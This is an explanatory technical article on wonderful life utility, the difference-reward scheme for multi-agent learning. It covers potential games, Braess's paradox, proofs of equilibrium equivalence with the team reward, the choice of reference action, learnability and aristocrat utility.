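# Wonderful life utility: rewarding each agent for the difference it makes to the global reward

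## Distributed optimisation as a game

Wonderful life utility (WLU) is a rule for rewarding the members of a team of artificial agents, such as robots, network routers or learning programs. Each agent's reward is the team's overall result minus the result that would have followed had that agent taken some fixed default action instead. Engineers use WLU when many agents act separately towards one goal, with no central controller. David Wolpert, Kagan Tumer and colleagues at NASA's Ames Research Center introduced it in the late 1990s. Most of its theory comes from game theory, because agents that each pursue their own reward, and whose actions affect one another, are playing a game in the technical sense.

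### The design problem

Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, considered systems such as constellations of satellites or planetary rovers, routing over a communication network or a power grid, and a large chemical plant. In each case the designer wants to maximise one number, the global reward $G$, which might be the quality of the scientific data that the rovers collect. Central control may be impossible because the devices cannot all communicate with the centre, the centre lacks the computing power, or nobody knows what it should compute. The designer therefore gives each device its own decision rule and its own payoff to pursue, and has to work out which payoffs will make $G$ large. Economists face a similar problem, but they have to work with people's existing preferences, whereas a designer of artificial agents can choose the agents' preferences.

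Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer give a toy example in *General Principles of Learning-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, adapted from a problem by the economist Brian Arthur. Every week, each of 168 agents picks one of seven nights to visit a bar. A night with $y$ visitors is worth $y\,e^{-y/6}$, which is highest at six visitors and falls towards zero as the bar gets more crowded. $G$ is the sum over the seven nights. The best arrangement puts six agents on each of six nights and the other 132 on the seventh, which adds almost nothing to $G$. This gives a $G$ of about 13.2. There are some $10^{142}$ possible arrangements, too many to try them all, so the agents have to find a good one by adjusting their own choices.

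Each agent $i$ picks an action $a_i$ from a finite set. The joint action is $a = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$, and $a_{-i}$ denotes the actions of everyone except $i$. Agent $i$ receives a payoff $u_i(a)$, which may depend on what the others do. A best response for agent $i$ is an action that maximises its payoff when $a_{-i}$ is fixed. A joint action is a pure Nash equilibrium if every agent is playing a best response, so that no agent can gain by changing only its own action.

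Some games have no such resting point. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. Whatever they show, the loser would do better by switching, which makes the other player the loser. A designer who sets payoffs carelessly can end up with agents that keep switching like this and never settle.

### Potential games

Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley described a large class of games without this defect in 1996. An exact potential game has a single function $\Phi$ of the joint action that tracks every agent's incentives at once. Whenever one agent alone switches from $a_i$ to some other action $b_i$, the potential and that agent's payoff change by the same amount:

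$$\Phi(b_i, a_{-i}) - \Phi(a_i, a_{-i}) = u_i(b_i, a_{-i}) - u_i(a_i, a_{-i}).$$

The condition for an ordinal potential game is weaker because the two differences need only have the same sign, not the same size. In both kinds of game, each agent has its own payoff function, and a single potential covers all the agents.

If the game is finite, it has a pure equilibrium. Let $a^*$ be a joint action that maximises $\Phi$. If an agent could raise its payoff by changing only its own action, the change would also raise $\Phi$ above its maximum, which is impossible. So $a^*$ is an equilibrium.

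The same idea shows how agents can reach an equilibrium without anyone computing $\Phi$. Suppose they start from any joint action and switch one at a time, each only when switching improves its own payoff. Each switch raises $\Phi$, so the process never returns to an earlier joint action. There are finitely many joint actions, so it must stop, and it can stop only when no agent can improve its payoff by switching alone, which is a pure Nash equilibrium. Matching pennies has a cycle of improvements, so it cannot have a potential of either kind.

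This argument depends on the agents taking turns. Consider a potential game in which two agents each earn 1 when their actions match and 0 otherwise. If they start mismatched and both switch at once, they are mismatched again, and this can continue forever. The argument also gives no useful limit on the number of steps, and the final equilibrium may be only a local peak of $\Phi$, where no agent can increase $\Phi$ by changing its action alone but several agents could by changing together.

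The designer wants a game whose potential is $G$ itself. Any change of action that raises an agent's own payoff then also raises $G$, and the joint actions that maximise $G$ are always among the pure equilibria (*Are Multiagent Systems Resilient to Communication Failures?*, 2017). Potential games also suit the two-step approach in *Decoupling Coupled Constraints Through Utility Design* (Li and Marden, 2011), in which the engineer designs the payoffs and then chooses the rule by which agents adjust their actions. If the payoffs form a potential game, many existing rules will reach an equilibrium, and the engineer can swap one for another without redesigning the payoffs.

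Three rules come up repeatedly in work on WLU:

- **Best response.** Agents take turns, and each switches to the action that pays it most given what the others are currently doing.
- **Fictitious play.** Each agent keeps a tally of the others' past actions, treats the observed frequencies as a forecast, and picks its best action against that forecast. Smyrnakis and Veres (2016), in *Fictitious play for cooperative action selection in robot teams*, note that this can converge very slowly, because each agent assumes that the others' strategies are fixed when they are in fact changing.
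- **Log-linear learning.** One agent at a time picks an action at random, with probabilities that grow exponentially with the payoff, so it occasionally takes a worse action and can climb out of a poor equilibrium.

### Selfish payoffs and the tragedy of the commons

The simplest scheme rewards each agent for its own local result. In the bar problem, the designer could divide each night's value equally among that night's visitors, so that the rewards add up exactly to $G$. But an agent on a night with $y$ visitors then receives $e^{-y/6}$, which is highest on the least crowded night. The agents spread out to 24 a night, where no agent can gain by moving, and $G$ is about 3.1, less than a quarter of the possible maximum.

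In a harsher version of the problem, only one night counts. An agent earns something if it attends that night and nothing otherwise, so all 168 turn up and $G$ falls to practically zero. This is a tragedy of the commons, in which individually sensible choices destroy a shared resource. Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer ran both versions with simple learning agents and found that equal division gave very poor results, which got worse as the agents learned.

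The same fault occurs in road traffic. Wolpert and Tumer (2011), in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, consider two highways between the same two towns. Each highway has a narrow stretch, with a cost of $10x$ per traveller when $x$ travellers are on it, and a wide stretch, with a cost of $50 + x$. If six travellers split evenly between the highways, each has a cost of $30 + 53 = 83$, for a total of 498. Suppose a new link, with a cost of $10 + x$, then lets travellers take both narrow stretches and skip the wide ones.

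One traveller takes the link and pays $30 + 11 + 40 = 81$, a saving of 2. But this traveller has joined three others on the second narrow stretch, and each of those three now pays 10 more. The total for all six rises to 524. A traveller from the other highway then switches too, to save 1, and the total reaches 552. All six now pay 92, and none can pay less by switching alone. The new link has made every traveller worse off, an effect known as Braess's paradox.

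This traffic game has an exact potential. Robert Rosenthal showed in 1973 that every congestion game, in which agents share resources whose cost depends on the number of users, has one. Each of the two switches improves the potential, by 2 and then by 1, but raises the total cost, by 26 and then by 28. So it isn't enough for the agents to eventually stop switching. Their switches also have to increase $G$, and payoffs that sum to $G$ don't guarantee that.

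Wolpert and Tumer require that a change in an agent's action raise that agent's payoff if and only if it raises $G$. They call such payoffs "factored", though "aligned" is a plainer word. When each agent chooses a single action, the condition is equivalent to $G$ being an ordinal potential of the game.

### The team reward and its signal problem

The obvious way to get alignment is to give every agent $G$ as its reward. Under this team reward, $G$ is trivially an exact potential, and no agent can raise its own reward while lowering $G$. The team reward leaves little to improve if each agent can calculate what $G$ would be under each of its options, with everyone else's actions held fixed.

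Most learning agents can't do that calculation. They try an action, observe their reward, and try again, while all the other agents do the same. If $G$ goes up after agent 17 changes its night at the bar, the cause may be agent 17 or any of the other 167. Wolpert and Tumer's 1999 survey describes one agent's effect as a signal "swamped" by the noise of everyone else's. To use the team reward, somebody must also measure $G$ for the whole system and broadcast it to every agent, which may be impractical in a large network.

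The size of the problem is fairly easy to estimate. Many modern agents learn by policy gradient, which means nudging their behaviour in whatever direction recent rewards suggest. *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) gives an approximate formula for the variance of one agent's nudge when $N$ agents share a reward:

$$\text{variance} \approx \sigma^2_{\text{self}} + (N-1)\,\sigma^2_{\text{others}}.$$

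The first term comes from the agent's own experimenting and the second from everybody else's. The second grows with the team, so an agent needs roughly proportionally more trials to learn equally well. The paper confirmed this growth in a simulated congestion game. Bagnell and Ng (2005), in *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, had already proved a similar bound. They showed that any algorithm that learns from a global reward alone needs, in the worst case, a number of examples that grows roughly linearly with the number of agents, $n$. They also showed that some algorithms need only on the order of $\log n$ examples where the problem supplies suitable local rewards. This saving depends on local rewards that don't mislead the agents, and the bar and highway examples show how easily they can.

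In the bar experiments, agents given the team reward eventually reached the best arrangement. They took 1,250 weeks when only one night counted, more than four times as long as with WLU, and 6,500 weeks when all seven nights counted equally, more than thirty times as long. The learning algorithm and its settings were the same throughout, so the difference comes from the payoffs.

Teams of language models have the same problem. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) compares the shared reward with an estimate based on removing one agent's contribution, which is closely related to WLU. Before training, the removal estimate for one role in the team had 0.41 times the noise of the shared reward with three agents, 0.15 times with six and 0.09 times with nine. In the nine-agent teams, copies of an agent that learned from the removal estimate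 beat copies that learned from the shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons.

Some designers keep the team reward and reduce its noise by other means. *s$^3$* (2026), which trains swarms of language-model agents, has eight independent teams attempt the same problem and scores each team against the average of the eight. Every member of a team gets the same score. Behaviour common to good and bad teams cancels out, and training reinforces whatever sets the good ones apart. The comparison removes the effect of problem difficulty, but a useless member of a winning team still gets full credit on that attempt, and only many more attempts will reveal that it contributed nothing. Running those extra attempts may be acceptable when simulation takes little compute, but probably not for rovers on another planet.

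### Where wonderful life utility came from

WLU was an attempt to keep the alignment of the team reward while removing most of its noise. It came from a research programme at NASA Ames that Wolpert and Tumer named "collective intelligence", or COIN, which aimed to build large systems of learning agents with little central control or hand-tuning. In an early application, described in *Using Collective Intelligence to Route Internet Traffic*, Wolpert, Tumer and Frank had routers pursue WLU instead of following the usual rule, by which each router sends its packets along the quickest path.

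The name refers to Frank Capra's film *It's a Wonderful Life* (1946), in which an angel shows a despairing man what his town would have become if he had never been born. Similarly, the payoff is the difference between $G$ as it is and $G$ with the agent's own action replaced.

Control engineers adopted the idea in the following decade, largely because it gave them a general way to turn an optimisation problem into a potential game. They used it to assign autonomous vehicles to targets and pursuers to their quarry, with each vehicle negotiating for itself. Smyrnakis and Veres, who give all the robots in their own study the same global reward, mention WLU as an option for teams whose limited communication makes a shared reward impossible. Reinforcement learning researchers use the same quantity under the name "difference reward".

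Game theorists had meanwhile arrived at the same idea through a different question. In 2002 Adrian Vetta studied how much a group loses when its members act selfishly, using games in which each player's payoff is exactly its marginal contribution to the total. In *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026), Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe that payoff as fundamentally equivalent to WLU.

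## The definition and the proof that it gives a potential game

### The formula

WLU pays agent $i$

$$D_i(a) = G(a) - G(r_i, a_{-i}).$$

The first term is the global reward that the team earned. The second is the global reward the team would have earned if agent $i$ had taken its reference action $r_i$ and the other agents' actions had stayed the same. The designer chooses $r_i$ in advance and can choose a different one for each agent.

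The second term holds the other agents' actions fixed. If a rover broke down, its teammates might cover for it, but $D_i$ does not account for this. Wolpert and Tumer, in their 1999 survey, call the replacement "fictional" and count this as a strength, because nobody has to predict how the rest of the system would have reacted. However, the designer needs a formula for $G$ that gives a value at joint actions the team never took.

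The reference action often stands for doing nothing. In *Cooperative Environmental Monitoring for PTZ Visual Sensor Networks* (2013), which concerns cameras that can turn and zoom, the second term is the value of the surveillance when camera $i$ views nothing and the other cameras carry on. *A Comprehensive Survey of Potential Game Approaches to Wireless Networks* (2015) defines WLU by the player's absence and also calls it "marginal contribution". But Smyrnakis and Veres point out that every player in a standard game has to pick an action, and there may be none that means "take no action". For example, a router with packets to forward has to send them somewhere. In that case the designer picks one of the ordinary actions as $r_i$, and the choice affects how easily the agents learn.

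### Why the global reward is an exact potential

Suppose agent $i$ switches from $a_i$ to $a_i'$ while the others stay put. Its payoffs after and before the switch are

$$D_i(a_i', a_{-i}) = G(a_i', a_{-i}) - G(r_i, a_{-i}),$$

$$D_i(a_i, a_{-i}) = G(a_i, a_{-i}) - G(r_i, a_{-i}).$$

The last term is the same on both lines. It depends on $r_i$, which the designer fixed, and on $a_{-i}$, which has not changed. Agent $i$'s own action appears nowhere in it. Subtracting the second line from the first therefore removes it:

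$$D_i(a_i', a_{-i}) - D_i(a_i, a_{-i}) = G(a_i', a_{-i}) - G(a_i, a_{-i}).$$

This is the definition of an exact potential game, with $G$ as the potential.

The proof works for any function $G$ of the joint action, however the agents interact, and requires only that $r_i$ be fixed. This is why *Are Multiagent Systems Resilient to Communication Failures?* can leave the choice of $r_i$ arbitrary. The equation holds for every pair of actions, so it still holds when an agent can switch only between some of them. The camera paper relies on this because, in its setting, an agent's current action limits which actions it can take next.

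### Two sensors

Two sensors each watch either site A, worth 3, or site B, worth 2. A site counts once, however many sensors watch it. So $G$ is 3 if both watch A, 2 if both watch B, and 5 if they split up. Each sensor's reference action is "off", which is used in the calculation but is not an action the sensors can choose in this example.

With sensor 1 off, $G$ is the value of the site sensor 2 watches. At (A, B), where sensor 1 watches A and sensor 2 watches B, sensor 1 gets $5 - 2 = 3$. At (A, A) it gets $3 - 3 = 0$, because sensor 2 covers A anyway.

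| Joint action | $G$ | Sensor 1's payoff | Sensor 2's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A, A) | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| (A, B) | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| (B, A) | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| (B, B) | 2 | 0 | 0 |

There are four ways for one sensor to move away from a shared site:

| Mover | Move | Change in the mover's payoff | Change in $G$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor 1 | (A, A) to (B, A) | +2 | +2 |
| Sensor 2 | (A, A) to (A, B) | +2 | +2 |
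| Sensor 1 | (B, B) to (A, B) | +3 | +3 |
| Sensor 2 | (B, B) to (B, A) | +3 | +3 |

The only other moves by a single sensor are these four in reverse, which flip both signs. Either sensor gains by leaving a shared site, so (A, A) and (B, B) are not equilibria. When the sensors are at different sites, either one loses 2 or 3 by moving. The pure equilibria are therefore (A, B) and (B, A), and both give the maximum $G$ of 5.

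A sensor earns the value of its site if it is the only one watching, and nothing otherwise. Piliouras and colleagues give the general rule that when $G$ is the sum of the values of the items the agents cover, an agent's marginal contribution is the total value of the items that it alone covers.

*A Potential Game Approach for Information-Maximizing Cooperative Planning of Sensor Networks* (2014) gives a less obvious case. Its $G$ is the information that all the sensors' readings together carry about an unknown quantity. Each sensor's payoff is the information its own readings add once the others' readings are known. This equals the total information minus the information in the others' readings alone, so the payoff is WLU with "take no reading" as the reference action.

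An agent's payoff and $G$ are guaranteed to change by the same amount only when that agent alone moves. If the two sensors swap sites, going from (A, B) to (B, A), sensor 1's payoff falls from 3 to 2 while $G$ stays at 5. Smyrnakis and Veres state the condition for an exact potential game as if it applied to any two joint actions, even when several agents have moved. Only the team reward, plus or minus a constant, could meet that condition. *Multi-agent learning using Fictitious Play and Extended Kalman Filter* (Smyrnakis, 2018) gives the standard condition, which holds the other agents' actions fixed, and WLU satisfies it.

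### Every payoff with this potential has the same form

The proof also runs backwards. Suppose a designer has found some payoffs $u_i$, by whatever method, for which $G$ is an exact potential. Let $f_i(a) = G(a) - u_i(a)$ be the gap between the global reward and agent $i$'s payoff. When agent $i$ alone changes its action, $G$ and $u_i$ change by the same amount, so the gap stays the same. This is true of every change agent $i$ could make, so the gap cannot depend on $a_i$ at all, and

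$$u_i(a) = G(a) - f_i(a_{-i}).$$

In *Simple Characterizations of Potential Games and Zero-sum Games*, Hwang and Rey-Bellet (2016) define a potential game as one where each player's payoff has this form, a payoff common to all the players plus a term that the player cannot influence. Two games whose payoffs differ only by such terms have the same best responses and Nash equilibria, so they call them "strategically equivalent". In *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, Wolpert and Tumer call any payoff of this form a "difference utility". This term covers more than the "difference reward" of reinforcement learning, which is WLU alone.

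So a designer who wants $G$ as an exact potential can choose only the functions $f_i$. Setting $f_i = 0$ gives the team reward, and setting $f_i(a_{-i}) = G(r_i, a_{-i})$ gives WLU. Economists use payments of the same form in mechanism design. WLU is the only payoff of this form under which an agent always earns zero for taking its reference action, because setting $a_i = r_i$ in the formula above and requiring the payoff to be zero gives $f_i(a_{-i}) = G(r_i, a_{-i})$.

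A designer may also be given payoffs and want to know whether they have an exact potential. Monderer and Shapley gave a test, which Hwang and Rey-Bellet restate. Two agents, each with two actions, take turns switching actions until both are back where they started. An exact potential would return to its starting value, so the movers' gains and losses would sum to zero. Conversely, if they sum to zero for every such loop, the game has an exact potential.

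For the two sensors, the loop from (A, A) through (B, A), (B, B) and (A, B) back to (A, A) changes the switching sensor's utility by $+2$, $-3$, $+3$ and $-2$, which add up to zero. Matching pennies, which has no potential, fails the test. With a stake of 1, the losing player gains 2 at each of the four switches in the loop, for a total of 8.

### The weaker condition of alignment

An agent's selfish improvements can help the team even if the two gains differ in size. Wolpert and Tumer's notion of alignment asks only that they go in the same direction, and their 1999 survey includes a theorem that identifies all the payoffs that qualify. The theorem covers systems that evolve over many steps. When each agent makes a single choice, it reduces to this: payoffs are aligned if and only if each agent's payoff can be written as

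$$u_i(a) = h_i\big(a_{-i},\, G(a)\big),$$

where $h_i$ is strictly increasing in $G$ for every fixed $a_{-i}$.

One direction is immediate. If the payoff has this form and the other agents don't change their actions, then any switch that raises, lowers or doesn't change $G$ does the same to the payoff.

For the other direction, suppose the payoffs are aligned, and fix the other agents' actions $a_{-i}$. If two of agent $i$'s actions give the same $G$, they must also give the same payoff. Otherwise the agent could raise its payoff by switching from one to the other without raising $G$, which alignment rules out. So for fixed $a_{-i}$, the payoff is a function of $G$. Alignment also requires an action that gives a higher $G$ to give a higher payoff, so this function is increasing.

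The function $h_i$ can be different for each $a_{-i}$. A designer could reward sensor 1 by one function of $G$ when sensor 2 watches A and by another when sensor 2 watches B, as long as both functions increase with $G$. WLU is the special case in which $h_i$ always has a slope of one and only its intercept depends on $a_{-i}$. Alignment for every agent means that $G$ is an ordinal potential, so the 1999 theorem describes all the games with $G$ as an ordinal potential, just as the formula with $f_i$ describes all those with $G$ as an exact potential.

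In an aligned game, an agent's payoff ranks its options in the same order as $G$ does. Wolpert and Tumer express this with a score called "intelligence", the share of an agent's possible actions that would have done no better than the one it took. In such a game, judging actions by the agent's payoff or by $G$ gives the same score, and every agent scores 1 at a pure equilibrium.

Even when agents' payoffs are aligned with $G$, a move that raises $G$ can lower other agents' payoffs, as the same survey notes. Suppose the reference action in the bar problem is staying at home, and one visitor moves from an extremely crowded night to a night with three visitors. The mover's payoff and $G$ both rise by about 0.23. The payoff of each of the three visitors already there drops from about 0.39 to 0.23, because each adds less to $G$ when the night has four visitors.

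Equal division shows the difference between exact and ordinal potentials. If the sensors split the value of a site that both watch, each gets 1.5 at (A, A) and 1 at (B, B). If they watch different sites, the one at A gets 3 and the one at B gets 2. A sensor that leaves a shared A therefore gains 0.5 while $G$ rises by 2, and one that leaves a shared B gains 2 while $G$ rises by 3. The payoffs are aligned because the directions agree, but the amounts differ, so $G$ is only an ordinal potential. The alignment also depends partly on the site values. If site A were worth 5, a sensor sharing it would get 2.5, which is more than the 2 it would get at B. Both sensors would stay at A, leaving $G$ at 5 when it could be 7.

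Even with the original values, the sizes of the utility differences matter when an agent is unsure what the others will do. Suppose sensor 1 uses fictitious play and expects sensor 2 to watch A with probability 0.7. Under WLU, sensor 1's expected utility is $0.3 \times 3 = 0.9$ for watching A and $0.7 \times 2 = 1.4$ for watching B, so it watches B. This is also better for the team, since the expected $G$ is 4.1 if sensor 1 watches B and 3.6 if it watches A. Under equal division, the expected utilities are 1.95 for A and 1.7 for B, so sensor 1 watches A. Averaging over the other agents' actions preserves an exact potential because the differences match in size, but it may not preserve an ordinal one.

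Wolpert and Tumer's 1999 survey and their *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives* use "exact potential game" more narrowly, as another name for the team game, in which every payoff equals $G$. Under Monderer and Shapley's definition, the team game and the game that WLU creates are both exact potential games.

### The same equilibria as the team reward

WLU and the team reward differ only by a term that the agent cannot influence, so any switch by one agent changes its reward by the same amount under both. Garrido-Merchán (2026) states as a proposition in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that the two games therefore have the same pure equilibria and the same "better-reply graph", which maps every improving switch available from every joint action. Every path of improvements under one scheme is thus also one under the other. Replacing the team reward with WLU cannot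 remove a bad equilibrium or add a good one.

For agents that can work out the payoff of each of their options, the sameness goes further and covers all three of the adjustment rules described earlier. Under best response, the subtracted term is the same for every option, so the same option comes out on top. Under fictitious play, the agent averages that term over its forecast of the others' actions, and the average is again the same for every option. Under log-linear learning, an agent picks action $a_i$ with probability

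$$\frac{e^{D_i(a_i, a_{-i})/T}}{\sum_{b} e^{D_i(b,\, a_{-i})/T}} = \frac{e^{G(a_i, a_{-i})/T}}{\sum_{b} e^{G(b,\, a_{-i})/T}},$$

where $b$ runs over the agent's possible actions and $T$ sets how often it experiments. The subtracted term contributes the same factor to the top and the bottom of the fraction, and the factor cancels. Given the same random numbers and the same rule for breaking ties, a team paid by WLU and a team paid by $G$ would make identical choices at every step. A simulation that compares the two schemes under these rules, with exact payoffs, should find no difference.

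WLU and the team reward give the agents different payoffs at an equilibrium. When the sensors split up under WLU, the one at A gets 3 and the one at B gets 2, so each would prefer to be the one at A. Under the team reward, both get 5 either way. Parrilo and colleagues (2010), in *Flows and Decompositions of Games*, call the terms that a player cannot influence the "nonstrategic" part of a game. They show that this part does not change the equilibria but strongly affects how efficient they are. This matters in economics, where the concern is the players' own payoffs, but much less to an engineer who cares only about $G$.

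Any advantage of WLU must therefore come from what agents can learn from their rewards and what information is needed to compute them. WLU can remove much of the noise that other agents add to the team reward. Suppose a hundred more sensors start watching sites of their own elsewhere. $G$ now depends on all of them, but their part of $G$ appears in both terms of $D_1$ and cancels, so sensor 1 still gets 0, 2 or 3.

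The proofs don't guarantee that WLU is less noisy than the team reward, though. In the two-sensor example, suppose sensor 2 chooses its site by tossing a coin. At site A, sensor 1 gets 3 or 5 under the team reward (variance 1) and 0 or 3 under WLU (variance 2.25). At site B, it gets 5 or 2 under the team reward (variance 2.25) and 2 or 0 under WLU (variance 1). Overall, WLU is no less noisy here. How much noise it removes depends on $G$ and on the reference action.

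The schemes also need different information. Under WLU, a sensor that knows the value of its own site only has to find out whether another sensor is watching that site. A short-range radio might be enough for this, and nobody has to broadcast $G$. But the team never plays $(r_i, a_{-i})$, so the second term of $D_i$ can't be observed and has to be calculated or estimated from a formula for $G$ or a simulator. If the designer can only measure $G$ after the fact, they can use the team reward but generally not the exact form of WLU.

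## Choosing the reference action

To compute WLU, the designer has to decide what an agent would have done instead of its actual action. Doing nothing is the obvious choice if the game allows it, but Smyrnakis and Veres point out that it may not. In the bar problem, for example, every agent has to attend on some night. The designer can add an imaginary "stay at home" action to the formula for $G$, use one of the seven nights as a default, or use an average over the nights. Any fixed choice gives the same potential and the same equilibria, but agents that learn by trial and error do much better with some choices than with others.

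### What stays the same

Suppose the designer changes agent $i$'s reference action from $r_i$ to $r_i'$. The agent's payoff changes by

$$G(r_i, a_{-i}) - G(r_i', a_{-i}),$$

which does not depend on $a_i$, so $G$ remains an exact potential and the pure equilibria stay where they were.

In the two-sensor example, site A is worth 3, site B is worth 2, and each site counts once. The reference action was "off". If sensor 1's reference action is "watch B" instead, its payoffs become:

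| Joint action | $G$ | $G$ with sensor 1 at B | Payoff with reference B | Payoff with reference "off" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (A, A) | 3 | 5 | −2 | 0 |
| (A, B) | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| (B, A) | 5 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| (B, B) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

When sensor 2 watches A, sensor 1 gains 2 in either column by moving from A to B. When sensor 2 watches B, sensor 1 gains 3 by moving from B to A.

The reference does not have to be an action the agent could take. Wolpert and Tumer, in *Reinforcement Learning in Distributed Domains*, prove for the bar problem that WLU stays aligned with $G$ whatever list of seven numbers replaces the agent's attendance. The list could put the agent at the bar on all seven nights, or at a seventh of a visit on each. The proof only requires that $G$ be defined for the resulting attendance.

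The choice of reference affects the size and sign of the payoffs. With "off" as the reference, sensor 1's payoff is what it adds to $G$. With B as the reference, it is how much more the sensor adds than it would have added at B, so it is negative at (A, A). If the agent can take the reference action, its payoff at a pure equilibrium is never negative, because it could switch to the reference and get zero. The payoff can be negative when the reference isn't an available action. In the best arrangement of the 168-agent bar problem, the 132 agents on the crowded night each get just below zero, because $G$ would be higher if one of them stayed at home, which the problem doesn't allow.

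The size of the rewards can affect a simple learner. If an agent starts with an estimate of zero for every action and receives 5 for the first one it tries, that action will look better than all the others, even if it is the worst.

### What the agents need to know

The bar problem also shows how the reference affects the information an agent needs. Let $x_k$ be the attendance on night $k$ and let $\phi(y) = y\,e^{-y/c}$ be the value of a night with $y$ visitors, which is highest at $y = c$. If an agent attends night $d$ and its reference is staying at home, its payoff is

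$$\phi(x_d) - \phi(x_d - 1).$$

If the reference is staying home, the other six nights appear in both terms of WLU and cancel, so the agent needs only the attendance on its own night. If the reference is an ordinary night $j$, the agent also needs that night's attendance, $x_j$. If the reference is attending every night, the agent's own night cancels because the agent is there in both terms, so it needs the attendance on the other six. If the reference is one-seventh of a visit to each night, the agent needs the attendance on all seven nights, as it does for the team reward.

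### Learnability

An agent that learns from its rewards has to pick out the effect of its own action from the effects of everyone else's. Wolpert and Tumer, in their 1999 survey, measure how easy this is with a ratio they call learnability. For a payoff $u_i$ at joint action $a$, it is

$$\Lambda_i(a) = \frac{\text{average over } a_i' \text{ of } |u_i(a_i', a_{-i}) - u_i(a)|}{\text{average over } a_{-i}' \text{ of } |u_i(a_i, a_{-i}') - u_i(a)|}.$$

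The numerator measures how much the payoff changes when only agent $i$ changes its action (the signal), and the denominator measures how much it changes when only the other agents change theirs (the noise). Doubling the payoff or adding a constant to it leaves the ratio unchanged.

A payoff that ignored the other agents would have no noise, but it would rarely be aligned. Sensor 1, for example, should watch whichever of A and B sensor 2 is not watching, and a payoff that ignores sensor 2 can't reward it for doing so. The designer therefore has to look for a highly learnable payoff among the aligned ones.

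The survey's theorem comparing WLU with the team reward uses a version of learnability for very small changes, with gradients in place of averages. To make sense of a small change in the bar problem, Wolpert and Tumer write an agent's choice as seven numbers, with a 1 for the chosen night and 0 for the rest, and let the formula for $G$ accept fractions. If $\nabla_{-i}$ is the gradient with respect to the other agents' actions, and $\lambda$ is this version of learnability, then

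$$\frac{\lambda_i(D_i)}{\lambda_i(G)} = \frac{\lVert \nabla_{-i}\, G(a) \rVert}{\lVert \nabla_{-i}\, G(a) - \nabla_{-i}\, G(r_i, a_{-i}) \rVert}.$$

The proof uses the fact that a change in agent $i$'s own action moves $D_i$ and $G$ by the same amount, so the two payoffs have the same signal. The learnability of $D_i$ divided by that of $G$ is therefore the noise in $G$ divided by the noise in $D_i$. The noise in $D_i$ is whatever remains of the other agents' influence after the subtraction.

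The ratio is large when the other agents affect $G$ in much the same way whether agent $i$ takes its actual action or the reference action. In the survey's example of the American economy, Jane Smith in Los Angeles affects GDP in almost the same way whatever John Doe does in Peoria, Illinois, so her influence nearly vanishes from his WLU. But the theorem does not guarantee a ratio above 1, and the reference action affects the ratio because $r_i$ appears in the denominator.

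For 168 agents spread evenly over the week, with $c = 6$ and staying at home as the reference, the survey gives a ratio of about 11, but its formula gives about 23. The table below applies the theorem to 60 agents spread evenly, with $c = 3$, the numbers from Wolpert and Tumer's later experiments.

| Reference | Attendance figures needed | Learnability relative to the team reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 1 | 18 |
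| A fixed night other than the one attended | 2 | 12 |
| Attend every night | 6 | 7 |
| One-seventh of a visit to each night | 7 | 19 |

These ratios are a rough guide. They describe a single joint action, but the survey recommends averaging over many. They are also calculated as if each night's attendance could vary independently, although a visitor who leaves one night has to attend another.

According to the survey, noise also hurts an agent that has finished learning, because the action that is best on average may be wrong for what the others are doing this week. No choice of reference action can help with this, because the action with the highest average WLU is always the one with the highest average $G$. A better reference can help the agent find that action sooner, but the agent still won't know what the others are about to do.

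### Averaging over the agent's own behaviour

In *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, Wolpert and Tumer look for the best term to subtract from the global reward. They define "opacity" as an average of the ratio of noise to signal, and prove that it limits how close an agent's expected "intelligence" score can come to 1. A high score therefore requires low opacity, though low opacity does not guarantee one.

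Under some approximations that they describe as usually benign, the payoff with the lowest expected opacity is

$$A_i(a) = G(a) - \sum_b p_i(b)\, G(b, a_{-i}),$$

where $p_i(b)$ is the probability that agent $i$ currently picks action $b$. They call this the aristocrat utility. It is positive when the agent's action did more for $G$ than its usual mixture of actions would have done on average.

*Theory of Collective Intelligence* (Wolpert, 2003) uses a form of learnability that makes the payoffs easy to compare: the difference between the average payoffs of two actions, divided by the square root of the average variance. Suppose both sensors choose their sites by tossing a coin. Watching A then gives sensor 1 an average of 0.5 more than watching B under every payoff in the table, so only the noise differs.

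| Sensor 1's payoff | (A, A) | (A, B) | (B, A) | (B, B) | Average variance | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team reward | 3 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 1.63 | 0.39 |
| WLU, reference "off" | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1.63 | 0.39 |
| WLU, reference A | 0 | 0 | 2 | −3 | 3.13 | 0.28 |
| WLU, reference B | −2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3.13 | 0.28 |
| Aristocrat utility | −1 | 1.5 | 1 | −1.5 | 1.56 | 0.40 |

The ordinary actions are the worst references here because one option always has a payoff of zero, while the other's payoff varies by 5 depending on what sensor 2 does. No payoff with $G$ as its exact potential can do better than the aristocrat utility in this example, but the aristocrat utility's advantage is tiny because a single other sensor creates little noise. With many more sensors at distant sites, the team reward would do far worse than the other four payoffs.

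The difficulty with the aristocrat utility is that $p_i$ changes as the agent learns. The designer computes the payoff from the agent's current probabilities, but the agent changes them in response, so the payoff is no longer the aristocrat utility for the agent's new behaviour.

For example, suppose sensor 2 always watches B. While sensor 1 picks A or B with equal probability, it gets 1.5 for watching A and −1.5 for watching B. Once it has learned to watch A 90% of the time, the subtracted average rises to 4.7 and the payoffs become 0.3 and −2.7. The true difference is 3 in both cases. But if the sensor last tried B while it was still picking with equal probability, it will compare 0.3 with −1.5 and estimate the difference as only 1.8.

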